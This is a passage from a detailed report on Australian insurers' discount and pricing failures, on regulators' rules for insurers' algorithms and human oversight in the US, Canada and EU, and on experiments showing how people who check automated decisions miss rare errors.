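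An outside service provider finally alerted IAL to the problem in May 2019, after finding the same one at another insurer. IAL investigated, reported itself to ASIC that September and removed the cup within three weeks.

ASIC sued in October 2021. IAL admitted breaking the law and agreed to a penalty of A$40 million, which the court imposed in June 2023. In mitigation, IAL argued that it had not intended to mislead anyone, that its premiums were not excessive, and that they would have been lawful if it had disclosed how it calculated them. It also said that a matching cap had protected other customers from steep increases. ASIC replied that no policy could benefit from the cap in a year when the cup applied, and that both mechanisms protected IAL's revenue. The judge accepted that IAL had not meant to mislead, but found that it should have known customers were likely to be misled.

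IAL's argument about disclosure affects how one classifies the error. The software did what its designers wanted, and the fault was that it did not match the documents. Someone who tested the software against its specification would have found nothing wrong.

### Why insurers took so long to notice

Many insurers did not know what they had promised. Some had no central list of past and present promises, so the 11 firms had to search more than 300,000 documents. They tested 2,000 promises across 500 products. One insurer required its lawyers to approve marketing material but had not written this rule down clearly, so staff consulted them only when they already saw a problem. Some policy documents offered discounts that the insurer had never intended to give, and staff had reviewed and updated those documents for years without noticing.

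ASIC also blamed poor testing and underinvestment in old systems, which had multiplied as insurers absorbed other brands. One insurer's software sometimes applied the wrong no-claims discount if, shortly before renewal, the insurer changed its view of who was at fault in an accident. Staff corrected the price by hand, but only after the customer asked. Another insurer recorded 13.5 million manual or other overrides of its calculated prices in the data it tested, with no reason on file for about 12.5 million of them.

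Insurers could not rely on complaints either. The cup applied only when a price was falling sharply, so the customers it affected had less reason than most to complain. In the example above, the customer's bill still fell from A$1,000 to A$900. Even insurers' own staff missed such errors. Eight of the firms found that employees or associates had not received discounts they were probably entitled to. One insurer, however, noticed a missing discount during a customer call, investigated and found a failure that had cost customers an estimated A$3.4 million.

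Insurers had also received warnings. ASIC publicised missing discounts at Suncorp in 2013, reported in 2015 that minimum premiums could undermine no-claims discounts, and issued another reminder in 2017. When an insurer announced large repayments, others often failed to check whether they had the same problem.

### Other ways to lose a discount

RACQ, a Queensland insurer, also gave smaller discounts than it promised, though no floor was involved. According to ASIC's *RACQ to pay $10 million for pricing discount failures* (2023), its policy documents promised certain discounts on customers' premiums, but RACQ applied them only to the base premium and left out some optional extras. For example, a 10% discount on a base premium of A$800 with A$200 of extras would be worth A$80 instead of A$100. RACQ admitted the breaches, which numbered at least five million over about five years, according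 to the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v RACQ Insurance Limited* (2023).

ASIC (2026) alleges that Auto & General, which arranges Budget Direct policies, advertised up to 30% off for buying online. About 39,000 customers lost the discount when they changed their policy during the first year, at a total cost of A$3.3 million, according to Insurance News' *ASIC sues over ‘misleading’ Budget Direct ads*. The company apologised and called the conduct "inadvertent". A reviewer who checked only new policies would have found the discount in place.

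In another case, ASIC (2024) alleges that QBE's pricing model may have reduced discounts for more than half a million customers, in some cases to nothing. ASIC also sued RACQ again, alleging that about half a million renewal notices carried a misleading figure for the previous period's premium (ASIC, 2025). Customers are most likely to judge a new price against that figure.

Pricing errors have continued to surface. In October 2026 the regulator of compulsory motor insurance in New South Wales penalised NRMA Insurance A$479,500 for eight pricing failures. One data error alone led NRMA to overcharge 41,000 customers by an estimated A$12.2 million, according to Insurance Business' *One data error, $12 million overcharged* (2026).

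### When it is unclear what the insurer promised

A second case against IAG companies is harder to decide. In August 2023 ASIC sued IAL and its sister company Insurance Manufacturers of Australia (IMA) over home insurance sold under the SGIO, SGIC and RACV brands. According to ASIC (2023), the companies used an algorithm to estimate how likely each customer was to renew at different prices, gave larger increases to customers who were more likely to stay, and then applied the loyalty discount.

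ASIC's 2023 report illustrates the general problem with a customer who receives a 15% loyalty discount but whose insurer charges her 20% more than a new customer with the same risk. Her price, relative to the new customer's, is

1.20 × 0.85 = 1.02

She pays 2% more than the newcomer despite her discount. The insurer took 15% off her premium, as it said it would, so whether it kept its promise depends on what a loyalty discount implies about the price before the discount.

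ASIC wants the court to read the promise broadly. Its *Third further amended originating process* (2025) seeks a declaration that IAL represented it would not use a customer's likelihood of renewing in a way that "may offset, or impair" the discount. The companies dispute the allegations and maintain that they delivered on their loyalty promises (IAG, *IAL and IMA to defend ASIC proceedings*, 2023).

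In February 2026 the court upheld IAG's claim of legal privilege over an actuarial report on its pricing, because an IAG legal executive had commissioned it to obtain legal advice (Insurance Business' *IAG defeats ASIC's bid to strip privilege from key pricing report*). The report might help to settle the matter, but it will stay confidential. Justice Anderson finished hearing the dispute over liability on 1 May 2026 and reserved judgment, but had not ruled by the end of August. Customers have also brought a class action in the Supreme Court of Victoria. Their *Consolidated Statement of Claim* (2025) covers, among others, people who renewed SGIO and SGIC policies between May 2018 and May 2024.

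### Comparing every price with the promise

A reviewer who opened the invented renewal would see a base premium of A$1,125, a 20% discount and a price of A$900, and would correctly conclude that the arithmetic was right. More time on the file would not help, because the reviewer would need the original A$950, which the notice did not show. The Federal Court likewise said that IAL's customers could not have detected the cup even if they had checked the calculation to look for it.

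A computer can instead check every renewal. For a simple percentage discount, it would calculate

overcharge = price charged − B × (1 − d)

and flag any result above a few cents. The check works only if B is the base premium before any floor or cup. With the original figure, the invented renewal shows an overcharge of

A$900 − A$950 × 0.8 = A$140

but with the base premium from the notice, the answer is zero. The person who writes the check should also work from the promise as customers read it and not from the pricing software. At RACQ, a check that copied the software's method would have left out the optional extras and passed every policy.

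Such a check would suit a small team because one cause can produce a very large number of flags. If a computer had flagged all 1,785,000 of IAL's affected renewals, staff would have needed to examine only a few to discover the cup. They could then have removed it and used software to calculate the refunds. Each reviewer would oversee an enormous number of decisions but would not have to search for the errors.

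ASIC now expects insurers to keep data on each policy and use it to test whether they charged the right price. It doubts that aggregate figures will be enough, and IAL's experience supports that view. The lost discounts came to only about 5% of the premiums that affected customers paid, a difference that could easily be missed in an average across all policies. But ASIC has not published results from insurers that run such tests routinely, so there is little direct evidence of how many failures the tests catch.

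Some promises are too vague to test this way. Insurers advertised discounts of "up to" a certain percentage without deciding who would get the maximum, so there was no rule for a computer to check prices against. Someone would also have to decide whether IAG's companies were free to charge loyal customers more before applying the discount, and then tell the computer which base premium to use.

Many insurers also did not keep the records they need. When one firm tried to recalculate a sample of old home insurance premiums, it matched the price the customer had paid in only 60% of cases. It blamed poor data, unclear past discount rates, manual overrides and rounding. For the other 40%, it could not tell whether the difference came from an overcharge or from gaps in its records.

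## What regulators require of insurers that use algorithms

Regulators in the US, Canada and the European Union have written rules on how insurers govern models, how they oversee AI and when a human must make the decision. None of the main rules sets a minimum number of reviewers, a sampling fraction or a minimum time per decision for insurers. Most require insurers to match their oversight to the risk, and let them assess that risk themselves.

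### Governing models

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. They told banks to keep an inventory of their models, have people independent of the developers validate each model, and review every model at least once a year.

Most insurers were outside its scope, but according to PwC's *The future of insurance model risk management* (2026), many built inventories, policies and validation programmes around it. These often had fixed review cycles and the same procedure for every model in a risk category. PwC thinks this rigidity tired people out and made the checks less effective, but it has an interest in that conclusion because it advises insurers on redesigning these programmes.

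On 17 April 2026 the banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which drops the annual review and makes the timing of validation depend on the model and its use. Banks should normally validate a model before first using it, but the Federal Reserve accepts that they may use it sooner if the business need is urgent, provided they limit its use or watch it more closely. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they may still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

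SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in many steps and acts on other systems. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to choose suitable controls. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use these systems. Because the guidance excludes simple fixed rules too, an insurer that copied its scope could omit both an AI agent that settles claims and a lookup table used to deny them.

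PwC sees the new text as a chance to validate models by use. A property insurer may use one storm model to set prices, calculate capital and decide how much reinsurance to buy. If the reinsurance contract is about to renew, PwC would have validators check that use first instead of reviewing all three on a fixed date. This would put scarce validators where a mistake would soon become expensive, but it could also leave slow errors unchecked for longer. Long-term care insurers' lapse assumptions, for example, were never urgent in any particular year, but a fixed schedule would still require someone to review them.

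Canada's Guideline E-23 will apply to insurers from 1 May 2027, when the version OSFI published in September 2025 takes effect. The previous version covered only banks and other deposit-takers. Firms must list their models, rate the risk of each, have someone independent of the developers review it, and monitor it until they retire it. OSFI's definition of a model includes AI. It also covers judgmental assumptions, so a list of accepted diagnosis codes might count as a model. The risk rating determines how often and how deeply the firm reviews a model. OSFI doesn't specify how many reviewers a firm needs, so a firm that rates its models as low-risk can justify a small team.

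### Governing AI systems

The NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states have since issued it to their insurers. It requires a written programme for governing AI, with controls proportionate to the risk to consumers. One factor in that risk is how much humans are involved in the final decision, so an insurer can justify lighter controls by placing a person at the end of the process, even if that person doesn't review the decisions.

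JD Supra's *NAIC releases highly-anticipated draft model bulletin on artificial intelligence systems* lists the evidence examiners can request under the 2023 draft, including records of validation and testing, contracts with vendors, and audits of whether vendors kept to them. The NAIC wrote a questionnaire, first called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, to help examiners request such evidence consistently. Twelve states began piloting it in March 2026, some in examinations they had already scheduled and others as a separate inquiry. According to PYMNTS, regulators renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to avoid confusion about its purpose, since it is neither a law nor a rating system.

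The August 2026 draft, which the NAIC (2026) published with its meeting papers, has four parts, in which regulators ask how many AI systems and models the insurer has, how it governs them, how its high-risk models work, and what data they use. Regulators can stop after the first part if the answers suggest little risk.

The NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* covers human oversight mainly in a question about systems that directly affect consumers. The insurer should explain whether there is a "human in the loop" (a person who takes part in the decision), whether volumes are high, how it finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. Regulators added this guidance after feedback from the pilot, according to the supplement's summary of changes.

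These are good questions, especially the one about staff cuts, but an insurer could answer them without revealing much. Suppose it replied that a doctor signs every denial, that volumes are high, that patients can appeal and that no one lost a job. All of this could be true of a company whose doctors spend a second on each case. The examiner would have to ask how many denials each doctor signs and how long they spend on each one. The draft includes neither question, though examiners may add their own.

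Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, told the regulators in August that "a human is in the loop" was the most consistent answer he heard from companies about governance. He mostly heard it in conversation and had seen little documentation. He suggested asking whether the reviewer has enough information, time and authority to question a result. He would also expect a company to give an example of a person challenging, changing or stopping a result.

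A single example of a reversed denial is weak evidence, though, because an insurer that issues 100,000 automated denials a year could find one even if reviewers almost never reverse any. An examiner would do better to ask for the share of proposed denials that reviewers changed and the results of an independent check on a random sample of the proposals. If reviewers changed 0.1% of proposals and the sample showed that 5% were wrong, the examiner would know that reviewers were missing nearly all the errors.

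### Tools that only advise

The dispute over advisory tools affects how many systems the examiners will see. According to the NAIC (2026) minutes, the ACLI (the life insurers' association) asked regulators to exclude such tools, but they refused. A Virginia regulator pointed out at the time that the 2023 bulletin already defines AI systems as having varying levels of autonomy.

Under the August draft's definitions, a model has a direct impact on consumers if it makes or suggests a decision, but generally not if it only provides "support", and the insurer chooses how to classify its own model.

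nH Predict shows how much could depend on that choice. UnitedHealth describes it as a planning aid, and a forecast that a patient will be ready to leave in 17 days does not literally recommend a denial. An insurer could call such a tool "support". But if managers expect staff to keep patients' stays close to the forecast, it works as a recommendation. An examiner would have to read the staff targets as well as the model's description to classify it correctly.

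Regulators also decided to count generalized linear models, which they had previously excluded. These models, a standard statistical method for setting insurance prices, now have their own columns in the grid, separate from generative and agentic AI. The grid still has no column for the number of decisions.

The pilot was due to run through September. The NAIC planned to take comments on the August draft for 30 days and on the next draft for 14 days, then consider a seventh version for adoption at its autumn 2026 meeting. The final wording may therefore differ from the August draft.

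### European rules

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if an insurer uses it to assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The category does not cover car insurance, home insurance or claims handling, so it would not include a European insurer's version of PxDx. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but not if they profile people. An insurer whose system scores applicants is therefore unlikely to qualify for the exemption by having an underwriter make the final decision.

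The company that builds a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The insurer that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Before using the system, the insurer must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights.

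When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, the Act normally requires at least two people to confirm the match before anyone acts on it. It sets no minimum number of reviewers for insurance. It also does not specify how long each person should spend checking a match, so two hurried reviewers could both accept the same wrong one.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the category that includes insurance.

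In August 2025, EIOPA issued an opinion to national supervisors on how insurers should govern AI systems that the EU AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. The opinion explains how existing insurance law applies to these systems and creates no new duties. EIOPA expects insurers to assess the risk of each system and then choose suitable measures for fairness, data quality, record-keeping, explanation and human oversight. It also expects them to assign responsibilities and train staff, but the opinion sets no staffing level. This may be more workable for a small insurer than a fixed quota, but it will make it harder for a supervisor to show that a particular team is too small.

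### Testing for unfair outcomes

Colorado and New York have insurers examine the results of their algorithms as well as follow procedures. Colorado's 2021 law, SB21-169, forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, or algorithms that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and certain other characteristics. Outside data might include a person's shopping habits or credit record. Life insurers have also had to follow governance rules under the law since November 2023, and the state extended these rules to car and health insurers in October 2025.

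Colorado's regulator proposed a statistical test for life insurers in September 2023. Insurers usually do not know applicants' race, so they would estimate it from names and addresses, using a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding. For each racial group, the method combines three pieces of information:

P(group | surname, first name, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(first name | group) × P(place | group)

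The insurer would then use regression to compare approval rates and premiums between groups, holding constant factors such as age, sex, tobacco use and the size and type of policy. Under the draft, a gap in approvals would trigger further testing if it was statistically significant and at least five percentage points. For premiums, the threshold was 5%. The insurer would next have to identify which variables contributed to the gap.

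In a simplified example without those controls, an insurer approves 90% of 8,000 white applicants and 84% of 1,000 Black applicants. The standard error of the six-point gap is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 8,000 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 1,000) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

The gap is about five standard errors, well above the usual threshold of about two, so the insurer would have to investigate. An insurer one-tenth the size with the same approval rates would have a standard error of 3.8 points. Its gap would be only 1.6 standard errors, so the insurer would pass. The draft would in effect hold small insurers to a looser standard.

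Errors in estimating race make gaps look smaller. Suppose 20% of the people the method labels as Black are white, and 5% of those it labels as white are Black. If the errors are unrelated to approval, the measured gap will be

6 × (1 − 0.20 − 0.05) = 4.5 percentage points

The larger insurer would then fall below the five-point threshold despite a true gap of six.

New York's Department of Financial Services took a less prescriptive approach in Circular Letter No. 7, of July 2024, which covers underwriting and pricing. An insurer first checks whether its system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer must look for a legitimate, lawful and fair reason for the difference. If the insurer finds one, it must search for a less discriminatory method that would still meet its business needs, and switch to it if one exists. Insurers should test before they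 use a system, regularly afterwards, and whenever they make material changes.

The department lists several possible measures but sets no pass mark, and the choice can alter how serious a gap looks. In the example above, the approval rate for Black applicants is 93% of the rate for white applicants. Yet their odds of refusal are 1.7 times as high:

(0.16 / 0.84) / (0.10 / 0.90) ≈ 1.7

Only the first figure sounds minor, though both describe the same decisions. New York encourages insurers to use more than one measure.

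A computer can run these tests on every case, as it can with checks on promised discounts, but neither state specifies how many staff should investigate the gaps. The tests also detect only errors that affect some groups more than others, so an insurer that wrongly refused 10% of applicants in every group would show no gap.

### Requiring a human decision

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from using an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make those decisions, after "reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. A tool that helps with these reviews may not base its output solely on data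 about groups of people.

The law covers reviews after treatment as well as before it, and its wording includes simple software, so Cigna's argument that PxDx is not AI would not exempt it. A doctor who signed 50 denials without opening a file would not have reviewed or considered anything. An insurer's best defence might be that the bill contained only codes, so the doctor had no history to consider and looked at everything available. That argument is weak when the decision is about what an individual patient needed, but a court could have to rule on it because California does not set a minimum review time or list the documents a doctor must open.

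Other states have used different wording, and the differences matter for batch signatures:

| Rule | What it requires | Would a batch signature comply? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | A qualified clinician decides after considering the individual patient | Almost certainly not |
| Arizona HB 2175, from July 2026 | A medical director reviews each denial individually, using "independent medical judgment" | No |
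| Texas SB 815, from September 2025 | No automated system may make a denial "wholly or partly" | Probably not, if the software selected the claims to deny |
| Nebraska LB 77, from January 2026 | An AI-based algorithm may not be the sole basis for a denial | Possibly, because a doctor also signs |
| Medicare Advantage rules, from January 2024 | The insurer considers the patient's history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes, and a suitable clinician reviews denials | No, if nobody considered those records |

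Arizona's wording is the clearest, since signing a list is not an individual review. Nebraska's is the easiest to satisfy because an insurer could argue that the doctor's approval was a second basis for the denial, or that software matching two codes is not AI.

The Medicare Advantage rules come closest to addressing forecasts like nH Predict's. CMS, which runs Medicare, told insurers in February 2024 that they may use an algorithm to help decide coverage, but may not substitute data about other patients for the individual's own circumstances. In CMS's example, software predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The insurer may not end payment based on that prediction alone and must first reassess the patient's condition.

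CMS's example rules out a decision made with no individual assessment, but an individual assessment can still rely heavily on the forecast. The insurer would comply on paper even if a case manager scheduled the reassessment for the forecast date and a doctor examined the records under pressure to agree.

All these laws are also difficult to enforce from paperwork alone, because a reviewer can sign a decision without having considered it carefully. The evidence against PxDx came largely from internal records of how many claims reviewers handled and how long they took. A regulator who wanted to enforce SB 1120 would need similar records, showing which documents each clinician opened, for how long, and how often the clinician disagreed with the software. Even those records can be misleading, since a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

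### Industry objections and regulators' replies

In 2025 the NAIC asked for views on whether to draft an AI law for insurers that states could adopt, according to McDermott's *Update on NAIC’s Consideration of AI Model Law for Insurers*. Mondaq reports that several insurers and trade groups preferred to rely on existing rules, such as those against unfair trade practices. They argued that regulators had limited capacity and should first learn how insurers use AI. Some urged regulators to work on the evaluation tool instead.

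Trade groups then criticised the tool too, Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. One concern was that questions would become obligations. For example, a company with no policy on retraining reviewers may feel it has to write one if an examiner asks to see it. The ACLI wanted the text to make clear that references to governance frameworks created no new requirements. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC group nearly set to kick off pilot test* reports that Wisconsin's insurance commissioner, Nathan Houdek, agreed to revise the wording. The August draft includes a disclaimer to that effect.

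Insurers also feared that many states would send them the same long questionnaire. The ACLI proposed that regulators accept any answer from the past 12 months. Dan Bumpus of Virginia objected that company operations change quickly and an old answer may no longer be relevant. The compromise lets regulators accept an earlier answer if it is still current. Another letter in the NAIC's collected comments called the section on data "overly burdensome" and asked regulators to delete it. The regulators kept the section but told examiners to narrow their questions to the purpose of each examination.

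Anthony Habayeb of Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, suggested replacing the count of models with yes-or-no questions, because companies struggle to determine which models affect consumers. Regulators refused, saying they would lose detail, but agreed to accept approximate counts or an existing inventory. Habayeb also proposed asking for total volume by function, which regulators did not adopt.

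The ACLI wanted to start with the treatment of consumers and write a separate tool for financial risk. Several regulators replied that the two cannot be separated, and an NAIC official added that state insurance departments lacked the resources to support two tools. The regulators who examine insurers' small review teams are also short of staff, so they depend heavily on what companies choose to report.

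Companies also worried about confidentiality and about penalties for what they disclosed during the pilot. Regulators agreed to cite the laws that protect examination records. Barbara Richardson of Arizona thought participation should be optional, but she would grant relief from penalties only for problems strictly related to the tool's questions. Otherwise, a company might have used the pilot to shield an unrelated violation.

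Unlike some professional groups, the American Academy of Actuaries supported a consistent tool as useful to both regulators and insurers in its comments, *Exposure Draft of AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2025). A draft federal executive order posed a larger threat to the project in late 2025 by targeting state AI laws. Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, replied that Congress had explicitly left insurance regulation to the states in the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945.

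California is still deciding whether it needs further rules. In November 2026 its insurance department began surveying insurers on how they use and govern AI, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). The department gave them until 30 December to respond and scheduled a public workshop for 15 December, with human oversight among the topics.

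## Experiments on people who check automated decisions

Laws such as California's depend on a person to catch a model's mistakes. The insurance cases suggest that people often fail to catch them, but rarely show why, because the cases have no control groups. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had little time, little information and a reason to hurry, so nobody can tell which mattered most. Researchers can separate such causes in an experiment by changing one condition at a time.

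### Rare errors are easier to miss

In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search images for a target. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, they found about 93% of the targets when half the images contained one, but only about 70% when 1% did. Psychologists call this drop the low-prevalence effect.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. About 1% of the cases the radiologists saw during that time had cancer. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one sitting, knowing it was a study. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their ordinary work and 12% in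 the study session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed at work were found by all six readers in the study session. The two settings also differed in ways other than how common cancer was, but the radiologists had more reason to be careful at work, where they believed the patients were real.

Targets can be far rarer than 1%. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes Mitroff and Biggs's study of a game in which players had to spot 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

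| Experiment | Share of common targets found | Share of rare targets found |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues, laboratory | 93% (in 50% of images) | 70% (in 1%) |
| Evans and colleagues, radiologists | 88% (in 50% of cases) | 70% (in about 1%) |
| Mitroff and Biggs, game players | 92% (over 1% of the time) | 27% (under 0.15%) |

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that people can distinguish targets from other objects about equally well whether targets are rare or common, but demand more evidence before reporting a rare one. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The average effect is probably overstated, because smaller studies reported larger effects, and more than half of the eligible results lacked usable data. One exception, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image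 Reading*, found no increase in misses when targets were rare, possibly because the task was easy.

Demanding more evidence is often reasonable. Suppose an odd detail appears in 80% of wrong decisions and 10% of right ones. If half of all decisions are wrong, a decision with that detail has an 89% chance of being wrong. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 7%

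A reviewer who has learned that such details usually mean nothing will start to ignore them and miss the errors they could have revealed. Attention also drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 people as they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

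### How a more accurate model can weaken its reviewer

A more accurate model makes fewer errors, so its reviewer is likely to miss a larger share of them. Decisions may still improve overall. If the model gets a share *p* of decisions wrong and the reviewer misses a share *m* of those errors, the share of wrong decisions that get through is

*p* × *m*

Suppose an insurer improves its model so that it gets 1% of decisions wrong instead of 10%, and the reviewers' miss rate rises from 15% to 30%. Out of 10,000 decisions, the number of missed errors falls from 150 to 30. Customers are better off, but an insurer that still believed its reviewers missed only 15% of errors would expect them to miss 15.

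An insurer that uses a more accurate model to decide more cases can still make more errors in total. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an agency halves its error rate while applications triple, so harmful approvals increase by half.

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* describes a field experiment in which recruiters assessed job applications with AI recommendations of randomly assigned quality. According to Harvard D3, the AI was about 99%, 85% or 75% accurate, another group had no AI, and the recruiters knew which version they had. Those with the 75% version made better decisions than those with the 85% version. They spent more time on each application and learned where the AI went wrong.

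The 75% version made 25 errors per 100 applications and the 85% version made 15. If the recruiters' only mistakes were AI errors they failed to correct, the group with the better AI must have missed a share of its AI's errors at least 1.67 times (25/15) as large as the other group did. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect, so experience alone is not a safeguard.

The accuracy a reviewer expects may matter as much as the true accuracy. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on AI reviewers, which may behave differently from people. In 40 pairs of reviews with a true error rate of 30%, reviewers told that the rate was 3% looked up about seven fewer facts per draft than those told the truth. If people respond similarly, a vendor that exaggerates its model's accuracy will also weaken people's review of it.

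### Experts who follow the model's advice

Researchers doubted human oversight well before the recent laws. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that they relied on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He warned that such policies create a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility. He proposed making institutions, rather than individual overseers, the main check.

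*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

The result of combining people with AI depended on which was better at the task alone. In one experiment, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached only 69%. In another, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. However, these experiments measured overall accuracy, and a reviewer who lowers it slightly may still prevent a few very costly errors.

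One experiment with professionals, on lending and hiring, comes fairly close to insurance work. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources staff in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned money according to how well a chosen applicant performed. The researchers randomly assigned 460 participants to decide alone, 474 to use an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 to use one that considered both and strongly favoured men. They told participants who used an AI which kind it was.

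In an experiment reported by the EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, participants followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because participants overrode it to suit their own preferences. The Lab concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination.

Automation bias is only one possible explanation. Participants saw the same facts about applicants as the AI, so they had no independent evidence against a recommendation. The discriminatory AI was also more accurate in testing (about 91% compared with 85%), and participants were trying to pick the best performer. In later interviews and workshops, they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. An insurer that rewards reviewers for low costs could expect similar behaviour.

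Even a little extra work can discourage corrections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably.

These experiments may overstate automation bias among professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks that matched their work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. Evidence of bias was much weaker where experts did a realistic task.

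Experts still miss many errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that researchers had deliberately made wrong. They detected 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four.

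### What the child-welfare screeners had

Some of the best evidence for human review comes from a fault in a child-welfare system. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report. If the predicted risk of a child being removed from home was high enough, the system labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

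The software sometimes calculated the score from incorrect data. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen. They studied 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding cases where the screeners had no choice.

When the software displayed a score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of cases whose true score was higher, but about 30% of the others. When an investigation should have been mandatory, they investigated at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low. Later visits supported these choices. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose risk the software had underestimated, compared with 15% of the others.

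Screeners were less successful when the score was too high. They closed 34% of all cases labelled mandatory and 43% of those that should not have had the label, so they still investigated most of the wrongly labelled cases.

The screeners paid some attention to the tool. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the cases that its correct score would have marked as mandatory, up from 58%.

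Several conditions probably helped them. They heard the call, which the model did not use, and could open the county's records, which still had the correct data. They also had time to look, had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and had the authority to disagree. Cigna's doctors reportedly lacked the patient's records. NaviHealth's case managers had the records but also had a target that discouraged them from disagreeing. Michigan's investigators had to apply the same wage-averaging rule as the software.

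De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test which condition mattered most because they studied past decisions rather than running an experiment. They question whether people who start work after a tool is introduced would do as well. The score errors were also often mild, and the screeners apparently corrected individual cases without discovering the fault that caused the errors. The county might have found the fault sooner if it had looked for patterns in the screeners' overrides.

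Later research also suggests that experts can improve on an algorithm. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that screeners with an algorithm produced smaller racial and economic disparities in investigations than screeners alone or a simulation of the algorithm alone. For disparities in children's health, the advantage over the algorithm alone was not statistically significant.

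But not every expert does this well. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, reports that judges often override algorithms but only some outperform them. Additional information helped researchers predict the better judges' decisions but not the others', which suggests that the better judges were using it.

### Planted test cases

An employer can make errors less rare by planting known errors among the decisions people check. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including searching in pairs and forcing people to respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was a short period of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

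Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, added planted targets to the work. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 real trials, 10% of which contained a T. Half the students also had 50 planted trials. These students found more of the real targets, whether the planted trials were scattered or came in a burst, and false alarms did not rise.

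In a later experiment, 81 people looked for two different letters. One letter made up 80% of the planted targets, and people's detection rate for it in the real trials rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Their rate for the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. Another group saw no planted examples of one letter, and their detection of that letter did not improve.

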